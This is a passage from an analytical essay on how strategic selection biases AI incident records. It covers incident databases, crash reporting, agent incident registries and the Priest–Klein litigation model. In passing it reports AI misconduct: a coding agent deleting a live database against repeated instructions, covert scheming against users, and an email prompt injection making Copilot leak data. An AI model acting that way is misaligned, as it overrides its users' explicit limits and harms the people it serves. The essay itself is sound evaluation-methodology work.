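# Strategic selection of observed cases as a bias in AI safety evaluation

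## Recorded failures and the failures behind them

Most of what the public knows about the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from cases that somebody decided to make known. A newspaper prints a story about a chatbot, a family sues the company that built it, a researcher posts a transcript, or a developer publishes some test results and withholds others. These cases are not a random sample of the failures that happened, which is a problem for anyone judging a system's safety from them. The problem is harder when selection is strategic, meaning that the people or organisations who decide what to make public have interests that depend on what the record shows. Legal scholars have studied a version of strategic selection since the 1980s, in the choice of which lawsuits go to trial.

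An AI incident is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. This definition follows the one used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers assemble mostly from news articles. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Incidents often become public through a journalist or lawyer, jailbreaks through the person who found them, and red-teaming results through whoever paid for the exercise.

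### The arithmetic of a record

A failure, for counting purposes, is any use of a system that ends in the harm or the forbidden output under study. The record is the set of failures an evaluator can see, such as a database, a body of verdicts or a published test report. Exposure is the number of uses, runs or people among which a failure could have occurred, and failures divided by exposure give the failure rate. Selection is any process that makes some failures more likely than others to enter the record. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure of a given kind gets in. Put together:

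recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three factors and criticizes raw incident counts for combining them. The identity holds by definition as long as each failure is recorded at most once and the reporting probability is the share of failures actually recorded. Applied in advance, it gives an expected count.

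Take two invented systems with equal use.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 40% |
| Recorded failures | 5 | 20 |

B fails half as often as A, but its failures are eight times as likely to be reported, so it has four times as many recorded failures. Someone who sees only the bottom row will therefore conclude that B is four times worse. The difference in reporting might arise because insurers use A in their back offices, while B talks to teenagers whose parents can take legal action. All 25 recorded cases can be genuine, so checking them more carefully would not remove the error.

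Something similar happens with car-crash reports in the United States. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report certain crashes that occur while a driver-assistance system is controlling both steering and speed, or within 30 seconds of its doing so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates accidents, reviewed the reports and found that by December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while seventeen other carmakers had reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla's cars send data to the company wirelessly, and 83% of its reports listed that link as how it learned of the crash. Ford also collected data wirelessly, but its programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio nearly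 two weeks late, from a post on an online forum. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, about a month afterwards, when federal investigators asked for details.

NHTSA cautions on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company with better data collection may show more crashes simply because it knows of more. Tesla may also actually have more crashes, because its drivers use the system for many more miles, because the system is worse, or both. NTSB acknowledged that differences in performance could contribute to the gap, but thought the gap was so large that something else probably contributed too. Carmakers do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have made or how far those vehicles travel, so outsiders don't know the exposure, and they don't know the reporting probability either. NTSB formally found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free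 Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the database likely undercounts such crashes.

Comparisons over time go wrong in the same way. In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots encouraged American users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought help with those thoughts. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The team estimated that bad conversations rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the share that went badly fell from around 60% to around 33% while database entries rose sixfold.

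The estimate is rough because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market, and OpenAI chose which figures to publish. When the team allowed for uncertainty, its model gave a probability of only 58.6% that harm per conversation fell while use grew, and 31.6% that there was no classifiable trend. The twelve entries also differ in kind. Six concern individual people, three are safety tests and three are composite stories about a general pattern. Even so, the sixfold rise mostly reflects something other than an increase in how dangerous chatbots are.

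### Passive under-reporting and strategic selection

Under-reporting is passive when failures go missing because nobody noticed them or thought them worth mentioning. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on the social network X for AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions, notes that many users who meet odd behaviour will not report it, and that less technical users may not find it noteworthy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, points to growing dependence on a chatbot and to subtle persuasion. These harms build up slowly and rarely produce an event that a journalist or a court could pick up, so a collection of incidents will lean towards acute and alarming cases.

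Other cases are missing because somebody had a reason to keep them out of view. The same search of X missed professional developers who could not or would not share transcripts because of confidentiality, and an employer who imposes confidentiality usually benefits from it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures (malfunctions, errors and successful attacks), but in 2% of cases involving harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

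Not all of that is concealment. American securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a search engine change that deprives foreign newspapers of readers may never cost the company anything. The matching also does not show what any executive intended. But it does show that what companies disclose tracks their own interests, so the filings are a poor guide to which harms are common.

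Some people have an interest in adding cases to the record, just as others have an interest in keeping them out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues public reports of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest that bears on which cases they collected and how they coded them. The declaration is to their credit and is not evidence that any entry is wrong. But a company that sells protection gains when failures look numerous, as do plaintiffs' lawyers and researchers who build their reputations on jailbreaks.

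The two kinds of silence overlap when an organisation can choose what it notices. Under the American crash-reporting rule, a carmaker must report a crash only after it receives notice of it. Consumer Reports (2026) objected in comments to the regulator that a manufacturer can therefore say it has nothing to report because it does not collect the data, even while it uses other data from the same cars to improve its product. It is unknown whether Ford ever reasoned this way, and the federal investigators did not say that it had. But the incentive exists, because a company that installs better crash detection will have more crashes to report. An evaluator need only ask whether the party that controls the reporting probability would benefit from lowering it, and does not have to prove a motive.

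The distinction matters most for trends. When two periods are compared, the identity becomes a product of ratios:

change in recorded failures = change in exposure × change in failure rate × change in reporting probability

If the reporting probability stays the same over time, it cancels out of the trend, however low it is. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals. Passive under-reporting is often stable enough for the argument to work. Strategic selection may not be, because someone decides the reporting probability, and people revise decisions when their circumstances change.

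*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, builds an incident index partly from the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, and notes that those numbers depend on how much the companies invest in detection. A developer that releases its next model with better monitoring will find more misuse, so its published count may rise even if the new model is safer.

The law also affects which failures are recorded. New American rules for crash reports took effect in June 2025. According to *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a crash with driver assistance engaged no longer has to be reported if a vehicle is towed but nobody is killed or taken to hospital, no airbag deploys and no pedestrian is injured. ETSC expected fewer reports as a result, regardless of what happened on the road. California requires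 developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI systems, the statute's provision on deception excludes deception found in tests designed to elicit it. A developer could therefore find a great deal of deception in such tests without having to report it to the state under that provision.

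Changes in audience interest also affect which failures are recorded. People send more incidents to the AI Incident Database when AI is in the news, and editors lose interest in a kind of failure once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes both effects and notes that the first can produce a false link between growth in AI use and growth in harm.

Suppose the maker of the invented system A fixes a fault, so that failures fall from 100 to 80 in the same 10,000 uses. In the same year, a new law raises the reporting probability from 5% to 20%, so recorded cases rise from 5 to 16. Critics will say the system has become three times as dangerous, and the maker, which knows the true figures, may regret complying so fully with the law.

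Deliberate misuse is even harder to assess from recorded cases, because attackers help determine which cases are observed. They do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either.

### The lesson from litigation

Court cases present the same difficulty, and scholars have studied it there for forty years. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, held that the cases courts try are not a random sample of disputes, because the parties choose which ones to settle. Verdicts therefore cover only the disputes that the parties failed to settle, which may be quite unlike the rest. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that this insight holds under nearly all models of litigation and that a large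 body of evidence supports it. They are much less confident in the 1984 article's more famous prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half the cases that go to trial. Extending the insight to AI incidents is an inference, because Priest and Klein modelled two parties bargaining over money, and a company deciding whether to publish a test result may not be bargaining with anyone. The question of who could have kept a case out of sight, and why they didn't, still applies to AI incidents.

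### Questions a selected record can answer

One genuine case proves that a failure is possible, and often shows how it happened, however the case came to light. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB recovered data on where the Ford's driver was looking. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert. The car's monitoring system classified him as attentive. That finding about the design would hold whether Ford had reported every crash or only this one.

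Mechanisms found this way can improve tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its 336 main records with InjecAgent, a set of tests in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent, and finds publicly recorded failures that involved no attacker. An evaluation made up only of attacks would miss them. The paper cautions against treating these disclosures as rates of failure in use. An entry also means only that a report met the registry's rule for evidence, so whether the failure was genuine still has to be checked case by case.

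A record also gives a reliable minimum for the number of failures that happened, but only after duplicates are removed. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in a second database, a news monitor run by the OECD. After they removed repeated entries and composite stories, three individual cases remained.

An analyst cannot tell how often a system fails from the number of recorded failures without knowing what share of failures was recorded. Five recorded failures in 10,000 uses mean a failure rate of 0.05% if every failure was recorded, 5% if one in a hundred was, and 100% if only one in two thousand was. To tell whether a rising count means that failures have become more frequent, the analyst must also know how the amount of use and the probability of reporting have changed.

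Ranking two systems takes some knowledge of their exposure and reporting, but less than measuring either system's failure rate. If two systems have equal exposure and one has four times as many recorded failures, that system is worse only if its failures are less than four times as likely to be recorded. In the invented pair, they were eight times as likely to be recorded, so the ranking was backwards. Tesla has 2,439 crash reports, nearly 25 times the 99 from the carmaker with the next highest total. The two could have the same crash rate if Tesla's exposure multiplied by its reporting probability were about 25 times the other company's, but the public data don't show whether it is.

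## Tracing how an AI failure reaches a public record

An AI failure can be counted only after somebody notices it, somebody realises that an AI system was involved, and eventually an editor or a piece of software adds it to a list. Any of these people can stop the case from going further, and some of them would be better off if they did. The first task with any collection of cases is therefore to list every step between the failure and the record, who acts at that step, and what they gain or lose by passing the case on.

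Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from an AI failure to a public record as a funnel with six filters. The filters and definitions below are theirs, but the people and motives are inferences.

| Filter | What has to happen | Who acts | What may hold a case back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm happens in a form that someone can notice | Users, victims, the company running the system | A company that looks harder finds more to answer for |
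| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | Victims, experts, companies | A company may prefer to blame the user or a supplier |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Companies, victims, police | Logs can become evidence in court |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Victims, lawyers, journalists, researchers, companies | Settlements and confidentiality agreements reward silence |
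| Capture | The database picks up the report | Volunteers or software | Volunteers have limited time and their own interests |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors or a language model | Editors want a collection that people can still use |

### Two failures and six filters

This section traces two failures modelled on examples from Mengesha and colleagues. In the first, a driverless car kills a pedestrian in an American city. In the second, a bank's credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English wrongly turns down a loan applicant because of her postcode. The pass rates below are imaginary. Each is the share of such failures reaching a filter that get through it.

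| Filter | Fatal crash | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 30% |
| Attribution | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | 98% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 5% |
| Capture | 90% | 20% |
| Scope | 98% | 50% |
| All six multiplied | 78% | 0.015% |

The crash is about 5,200 times as likely to reach the database as the loan refusal, although no single filter favours it by more than 19 to 1. Each recorded crash would stand for about 1.3 real ones, and each recorded refusal for about 6,700. Repairing one filter would still leave nearly all such refusals unrecorded. A law that forced the bank to disclose every error it had on file would produce a twentyfold increase in the chance that a refusal is recorded, but only to 0.3%.

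Multiplying the rates works only if each rate applies to the cases that survived the earlier filters. A journalist may publish half the stories that people bring her, but people bring her the ones they think are scandalous. She would publish a much smaller share if they brought her every failure.

Real pass rates are mostly unknown, though there is some evidence about particular filters. Attribution, for example, is often incomplete. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the cases in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, gave Booth the example of scams on Facebook and Instagram, where the press names Meta, which owns both platforms, but not the tool that made the scam. The case is then recorded in the database without being counted against the tool's developer.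 Google, OpenAI and several other companies back a scheme for marking AI-generated files so that people can trace them. If it works, it may well raise those companies' own incident counts.

Companies also dispute attribution. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

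Determined victims, or people acting for them, can sometimes make a case public when the usual channels work poorly. In 2023, reports emerged that students at a New Jersey high school had shared AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Police recovered no images, so they had trouble tracing the source. The case became widely known anyway because parents wrote to one another, held meetings and pressed the school to act. Most victims have less help, and some cannot speak for themselves. Every account of the child-related incidents behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

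### How the main catalogues collect cases

The AI Incident Database started from a list of links that two researchers had put together. A research assistant took search terms from the links, ran them through Google, and read the promising results on the first three pages, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*. Google's ranking was therefore one of the original filters. According to the same page, readers should treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents".

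Volunteers now supply the cases. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article and send it in, although some run searches or set up keyword alerts. Richards and colleagues found that the most prolific submitters were current or former editors. Richards and colleagues also found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and suspected the number was high because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. Anyone who used the database to rank police technologies by danger would partly be measuring those editors' interests.

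Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it got. One submitter told Richards and colleagues that he or she stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing new, or when time ran out.

Editors then apply the scope filter. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the current rules. Editors check whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They normally leave out benchmark failures, attack demonstrations that hurt nobody, ordinary outages, and statistics that can't be broken down into events.

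These rules suit an archive of events, but they limit what anyone can learn from it. If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court decision, the mistake becomes an incident when the lawyer files the document, but normally not when a colleague catches it in a private draft. Near misses count only when something outside the system prevented the harm, so a dangerous robot that a worker switches off qualifies, while one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not. The database therefore holds few cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, and nobody can use it to estimate how often safeguards work.

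The rules also fit some harms badly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the damage to families had no clear end. Editors can give the scandal a single record or treat each family's experience as a separate incident, which makes an enormous difference to the count. The loan refusal in the invented example would raise the same problem, because an editor is more likely to hear about a pattern of refusals than about one applicant's.

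The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software for most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated news. The methodology page gives the number of events left each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, so about 1% to 3% of AI news events pass these filters.

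The OECD monitor can add articles to an existing entry for only four days. If a death makes the news in March and the family sues in September, the monitor will probably record the lawsuit as a new event, while editors at the AI Incident Database would attach it to the original incident. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The monitor covers more news, but some of the difference comes from double counting and from including general articles about a trend.

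Finding the same pattern in both collections may not confirm it, since both depend on much the same press coverage. Neither is a complete list even of the cases that reached the news. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the two with a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone. AIAAIC is curated by hand and is somewhat larger than the AI Incident Database, with 2,249 records to the database's 1,505, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The OECD has also used its monitor to study the press itself. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks how attention moves among them, which can be measured directly from news data.

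The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to cases already in the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these labels, in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. They agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the tracker's team improved the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers' settled answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. However, the team had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, and it plans to hold some incidents back for a proper test.

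Good labels make comparable cases easier to find, but they don't change which cases were selected. Booth used the tracker to report that incidents involving malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The figure measures growth in reports, and Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explained part of the overall rise.

### How a case became public, and what it can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes in unusual detail how it selected its records. The search covered 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. It found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Every record needed a working link and a supporting verbatim quotation. The statistics exclude a further 52 leads for which no support could be retrieved.

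The registry records how each event became public, called its disclosure class, and separately whether anyone suffered a real consequence. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry lists this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

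| How the failure became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm appears in 179 of the 202 field and safety-failure records, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. In one of those five, a demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. But researchers who find a weakness usually try to report it before anyone gets hurt, while journalists tend to hear about an agent after it has done damage.

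Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but this share mostly reflects how many records of each kind were collected. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have fallen to about a quarter without any agent becoming safer.

The registry's breakdown suggests that disclosure class also explains why realised harm is more common in records of more autonomous agents, so the pattern may not show that autonomy causes harm. The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. Realised harm appears in 8% of records for simple assistants, 8% for agents that need a person's approval for consequential steps, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

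| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | Share that are field or safety-failure records | Harm within field and safety-failure records | Harm within disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

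At every level of autonomy, harm is common in field and safety-failure records and rare in disclosures and demonstrations. The mix of record types differs between levels. Nearly all the records about assistants come from researchers, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents come from the field. Recalculating the harm shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix gives 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some of these figures depend on one or two records, so they are too uncertain to show that the levels are equal, but the steep rise with autonomy disappears.

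Agents that act without supervision may still do more damage in the field, and that damage is what produces field records. If so, comparing agents within a disclosure class would hide the effect the analyst was looking for. Another possible explanation is that researchers prefer to test assistants. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many times agents ran at each level of autonomy and how many of those runs ended in harm, and the registry has no such figures.

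A few publishers strongly influence the results. Of the 336 records, 75 come from a single website run by an independent researcher, and none of those 75 involves realised harm. Excluding them raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The usual statistical margin around the 24% figure runs from 20% to 29%, so leaving out one website moves the result outside it. The 40% figure is no closer to the truth about agents in use, because it too depends on how much each publisher produced.

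The authors' work for a security company is especially relevant to the capture and scope filters. One person made or settled all the initial labels, and a second reviewed them with the first person's answers visible, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree independently. Still, the authors declined to count the Copilot leak as real harm, and they keep a record of which candidates they merged so that others can check. The choice of sources is harder to check. Advisories and researchers' disclosures contain many of the weaknesses that security companies offer to fix, and a team with a different business might have searched elsewhere.

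### Whether news reports are any use for learning

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the industry can avoid repeating them. He introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). Several critics have since objected that the news reports it collects contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from.

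The critics have a good case. The database invited developers and the organisations using their systems to respond to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found responses attached to only 5.8% of new incidents. When they read the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, they found that 97% were not official responses. Many were reactions from victims or politicians, or a spokesperson's remarks to a journalist who had sought comment. The Agent Incident Registry, which set out to record mechanisms, has a similar gap, as the sources for 390 of its 487 records give no information on whether the agent's safeguards held.

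Readers can learn a lot about an incident's causes from public records when somebody with legal powers has investigated it. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from public reports, because official investigators had published their findings. Most incidents in the database never get such an investigation.

Richards and colleagues accept the criticism and instead use the database's news reports as evidence of how people assign responsibility after an AI system causes harm. An angry quotation from a parent is useful data for that purpose. In a study of 962 incidents, they expected organisations that were easy to identify to face more pressure to respond, but found roughly the opposite. Cases in which one known organisation had both built and used the system made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with tagged responses.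 Cases in which both the developer and the user were unknown made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. About 80% of the unknown cases involved deepfakes, and parents, celebrities and legislators seem to have acted because there was no one to hold responsible.

This is a better use of the material, but it is still subject to selection. Only 48 incidents had tagged responses, so the percentages are based on small numbers. Editors also began tagging responses in 2023, around the time that deepfakes overtook self-driving cars and facial recognition in the database, and that timing may explain some of the link between unknown developers and public reaction. The individual case histories are more reliable, since a reader can follow who did what after an incident without assuming that it was typical. A later study of responses to AI incidents, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026),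 draws on 9,705 news articles and limits its conclusions to "media-visible" responses, which seems right.

### Mapping the filters of a data set

The following steps work for a database, a set of court cases or a developer's published test results.

1. Find out what one entry represents. It may be an event, an article, a lawsuit or a whole campaign with thousands of victims. Check what happens when a second report about the same event arrives.
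2. Pick about twenty entries at random and trace each one back to the failure. Write down who noticed it, who blamed the AI system, what evidence survived, who made it public, how the collectors found it and which rule let it in. Choosing at random matters, because the entries that come to mind are the famous ones.
3. At each filter, name the person who could have stopped the case and what that person would have gained by doing so. Do the same for anyone who gained by pushing it through.
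4. Invent a dull failure that ought to be in the data and follow it forward until it gets stuck.
5. Sort the entries by how they became public and compare the outcomes. If the route nearly determines the outcome, as in the Agent Incident Registry, the overall percentage mostly describes the mixture of routes. Then remove the largest sources one at a time and see how far the result moves.
6. List every change to the filters during the period, such as a new reporting law, a new edition of the editors' rules or a switch to automated collection. Atherton and McGregor warn that even merging two duplicate company names can change a company's count when nothing has happened in the world.
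7. Put a rough range on each pass rate, separately for the kinds of failure under comparison. Where nobody can defend even a rough range, leave the filter blank.

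## Predicting which disputes go to trial: the Priest–Klein model

The interests of the people who control a filter may show which kinds of cases it favours, even when nobody can measure how many it lets through. For lawsuits, the filter is the settlement negotiation, in which both sides have money at stake. Priest and Klein's model starts from those stakes and predicts which disputes will reach a verdict.

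No one appears to have fitted the model to disputes about AI, so the chatbot lawsuits in this section are invented.

### The model step by step

Suppose a user sues the maker of a chatbot for failing to take reasonable precautions. The model represents the dispute as a point y on a line, with worse conduct by the company further to the right. The court's decision standard is another point, y∗. The plaintiff wins if y is greater than y∗ and loses otherwise. For negligence cases, Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, suggest letting y be the amount the defendant should have spent on precautions minus the amount it did spend, which puts y∗ at zero.

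The court makes no mistakes in this model, so the facts settle who would win. But the parties don't know the facts exactly. They both know y∗, and each estimates y with some error:

y_p = y + plaintiff's error

y_d = y + defendant's error

The two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ (sigma). About two thirds of estimates therefore fall within one σ of the truth. Each side knows that its estimate is imprecise, and converts it into a probability that the plaintiff will win:

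P_p = Φ((y_p − y∗)/σ)

P_d = Φ((y_d − y∗)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A party whose estimate falls exactly on the standard gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning, and one whose estimate falls one σ below it gives the plaintiff 16%. P_d is the defendant's view of the plaintiff's chances, so a confident defendant has a low P_d.

The remaining symbols are amounts of money. J is the damages the defendant pays if the plaintiff wins. C_p and C_d are what the plaintiff and the defendant would spend on a trial, and S_p and S_d are what they would spend on reaching a settlement. The plaintiff expects to gain P_p J − C_p from a trial, while a settlement of x dollars would leave her with x − S_p. The lowest settlement she will accept is therefore

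P_p J − C_p + S_p

The defendant expects a trial to cost P_d J + C_d and a settlement to cost x + S_d, so the most it will pay is

P_d J + C_d − S_d

If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, no settlement suits both of them and they go to trial. Writing C for the two sides' combined trial costs and S for their combined settlement costs, that condition simplifies to

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

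A trial happens when the plaintiff rates her chances of winning higher than the defendant does, and the gap is large enough to outweigh what they would save by settling. Economists call this the Landes–Posner–Gould condition. It assumes that both sides care only about their average gains and losses, and that the defendant stands to lose the same amount, J, that the plaintiff stands to win.

The model also assumes that the parties settle whenever there is an amount they would both accept. Klerman and Lee consider this much less obvious than the other assumptions. Two people who would both accept $30,000 can still end up in court if each holds out for better terms.

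### Why close cases go to trial

Suppose J is $100,000, and each side would spend $12,000 on a trial or $2,000 on a settlement. C − S is then $20,000, so the parties go to trial if their probabilities differ by more than 20 percentage points. The table compares two disputes, using pairs of estimates from Klerman and Lee's review. In both, the defendant's estimate is one σ below the plaintiff's.

| | Close dispute | Weak dispute |
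|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate | On the standard | 2σ below it |
| Defendant's estimate | 1σ below it | 3σ below it |
| P_p | 50% | 2.3% |
| P_d | 16% | 0.1% |
| Gap | 34 points | 2 points |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $40,000 | −$7,700 |
| Most the defendant will pay | $26,000 | $10,100 |
| Outcome | Trial | Settlement |

The parties disagree about the facts by the same amount in both disputes, but the disagreement affects who they think will win only in the close one. A normal curve is tall in the middle and thin at the ends, so a shift of one σ changes the probability a great deal near the standard but very little far from it.

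The negative figure means that the plaintiff in the weak dispute would expect to lose money at trial. Priest and Klein assumed that a plaintiff can always credibly threaten a trial, so in their model this defendant may still pay something to settle. In reality the defendant might refuse, expecting her to drop the case. Lee and Klerman point out that trial results are the same if such plaintiffs never sue, provided C − S is at least as large as the plaintiff's own trial costs, because their cases would not have gone to trial anyway. A fuller treatment would be more complicated, because a defendant who knew that weak plaintiffs stay away would take the remaining ones more seriously.

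Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, explain the same effect with a car accident. The speed limit is 30 miles per hour, and each side's estimate of the driver's speed may be off by about 5. If she was doing 50, she may think it was 45 and the injured person may think it was 55, but they agree that she was speeding, so they settle. If she was doing 30, she may think it was 25 and he may think it was 35, so both expect to win. With σ at 5 miles per hour, the probabilities they assign to her having been speeding differ by about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 68 in the second.

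Most close disputes still settle, because a trial happens only when the errors make both sides optimistic. If the driver thinks she was doing 35 and the injured person thinks she was doing 25, each expects to lose, so they settle easily. With a threshold of 20 points, the model's formulas give the following chances of a trial.

| Distance of the dispute from the standard | Chance of a trial |
|---|---|
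| None | 32% |
| 1σ | 24% |
| 2σ | 9% |
| 3σ | 1.4% |

A dispute that falls just on the plaintiff's side of the standard is exactly as likely to go to trial as one that falls just on the defendant's side.

### A thousand disputes

To see how this affects verdicts, suppose there are 1,000 disputes. The defendant would clearly win 700, the plaintiff would clearly win 100, and the other 200 are even, meaning the plaintiff would win half of them. Suppose also that 1% of the clear disputes and 30% of the even ones go to trial, which is close to what the model gives for disputes 3σ from the standard and those right at it.

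| | Clear defence wins | Even | Clear plaintiff wins | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Plaintiff would win | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 (20%) |
| Trials | 7 | 60 | 1 | 68 |
| Plaintiff wins at trial | 0 | 30 | 1 | 31 (46%) |

If these were complaints about chatbots, someone who read all 68 verdicts would think nearly half of such complaints had merit, when only a fifth did. They would be misled even though every verdict is correct, because 60 of the 68 trials came from the 200 even disputes.

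Suppose the companies become more careless, and the mix changes to 500 clear defence wins, 200 even disputes and 300 clear plaintiff wins. Plaintiffs would now win 400 of the 1,000 disputes, so the true share has doubled to 40%. But there are still 68 trials (5, 60 and 3 from the three groups), and plaintiffs win 33 of them, or 49%. An analyst would need about 4,500 trials from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small at the usual 5% significance level.

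The result depends heavily on what share of clear disputes goes to trial. If 10% did, plaintiffs would win 40 of 140 trials (29%) under the original mix and 60 of 140 (43%) under the new one, and about 170 trials from each period would be enough to detect the difference. So verdicts can be nearly useless or fairly informative about the underlying disputes, depending on that share, which cannot be determined from the verdicts alone.

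### Six hypotheses and their proofs

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations but didn't prove them, and for three decades scholars disagreed about exactly what the claims were. Lee and Klerman then separated six hypotheses and worked out which ones hold. Their 2016 article addresses five of them, and *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) had already addressed the sixth.

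| Hypothesis | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes | True |
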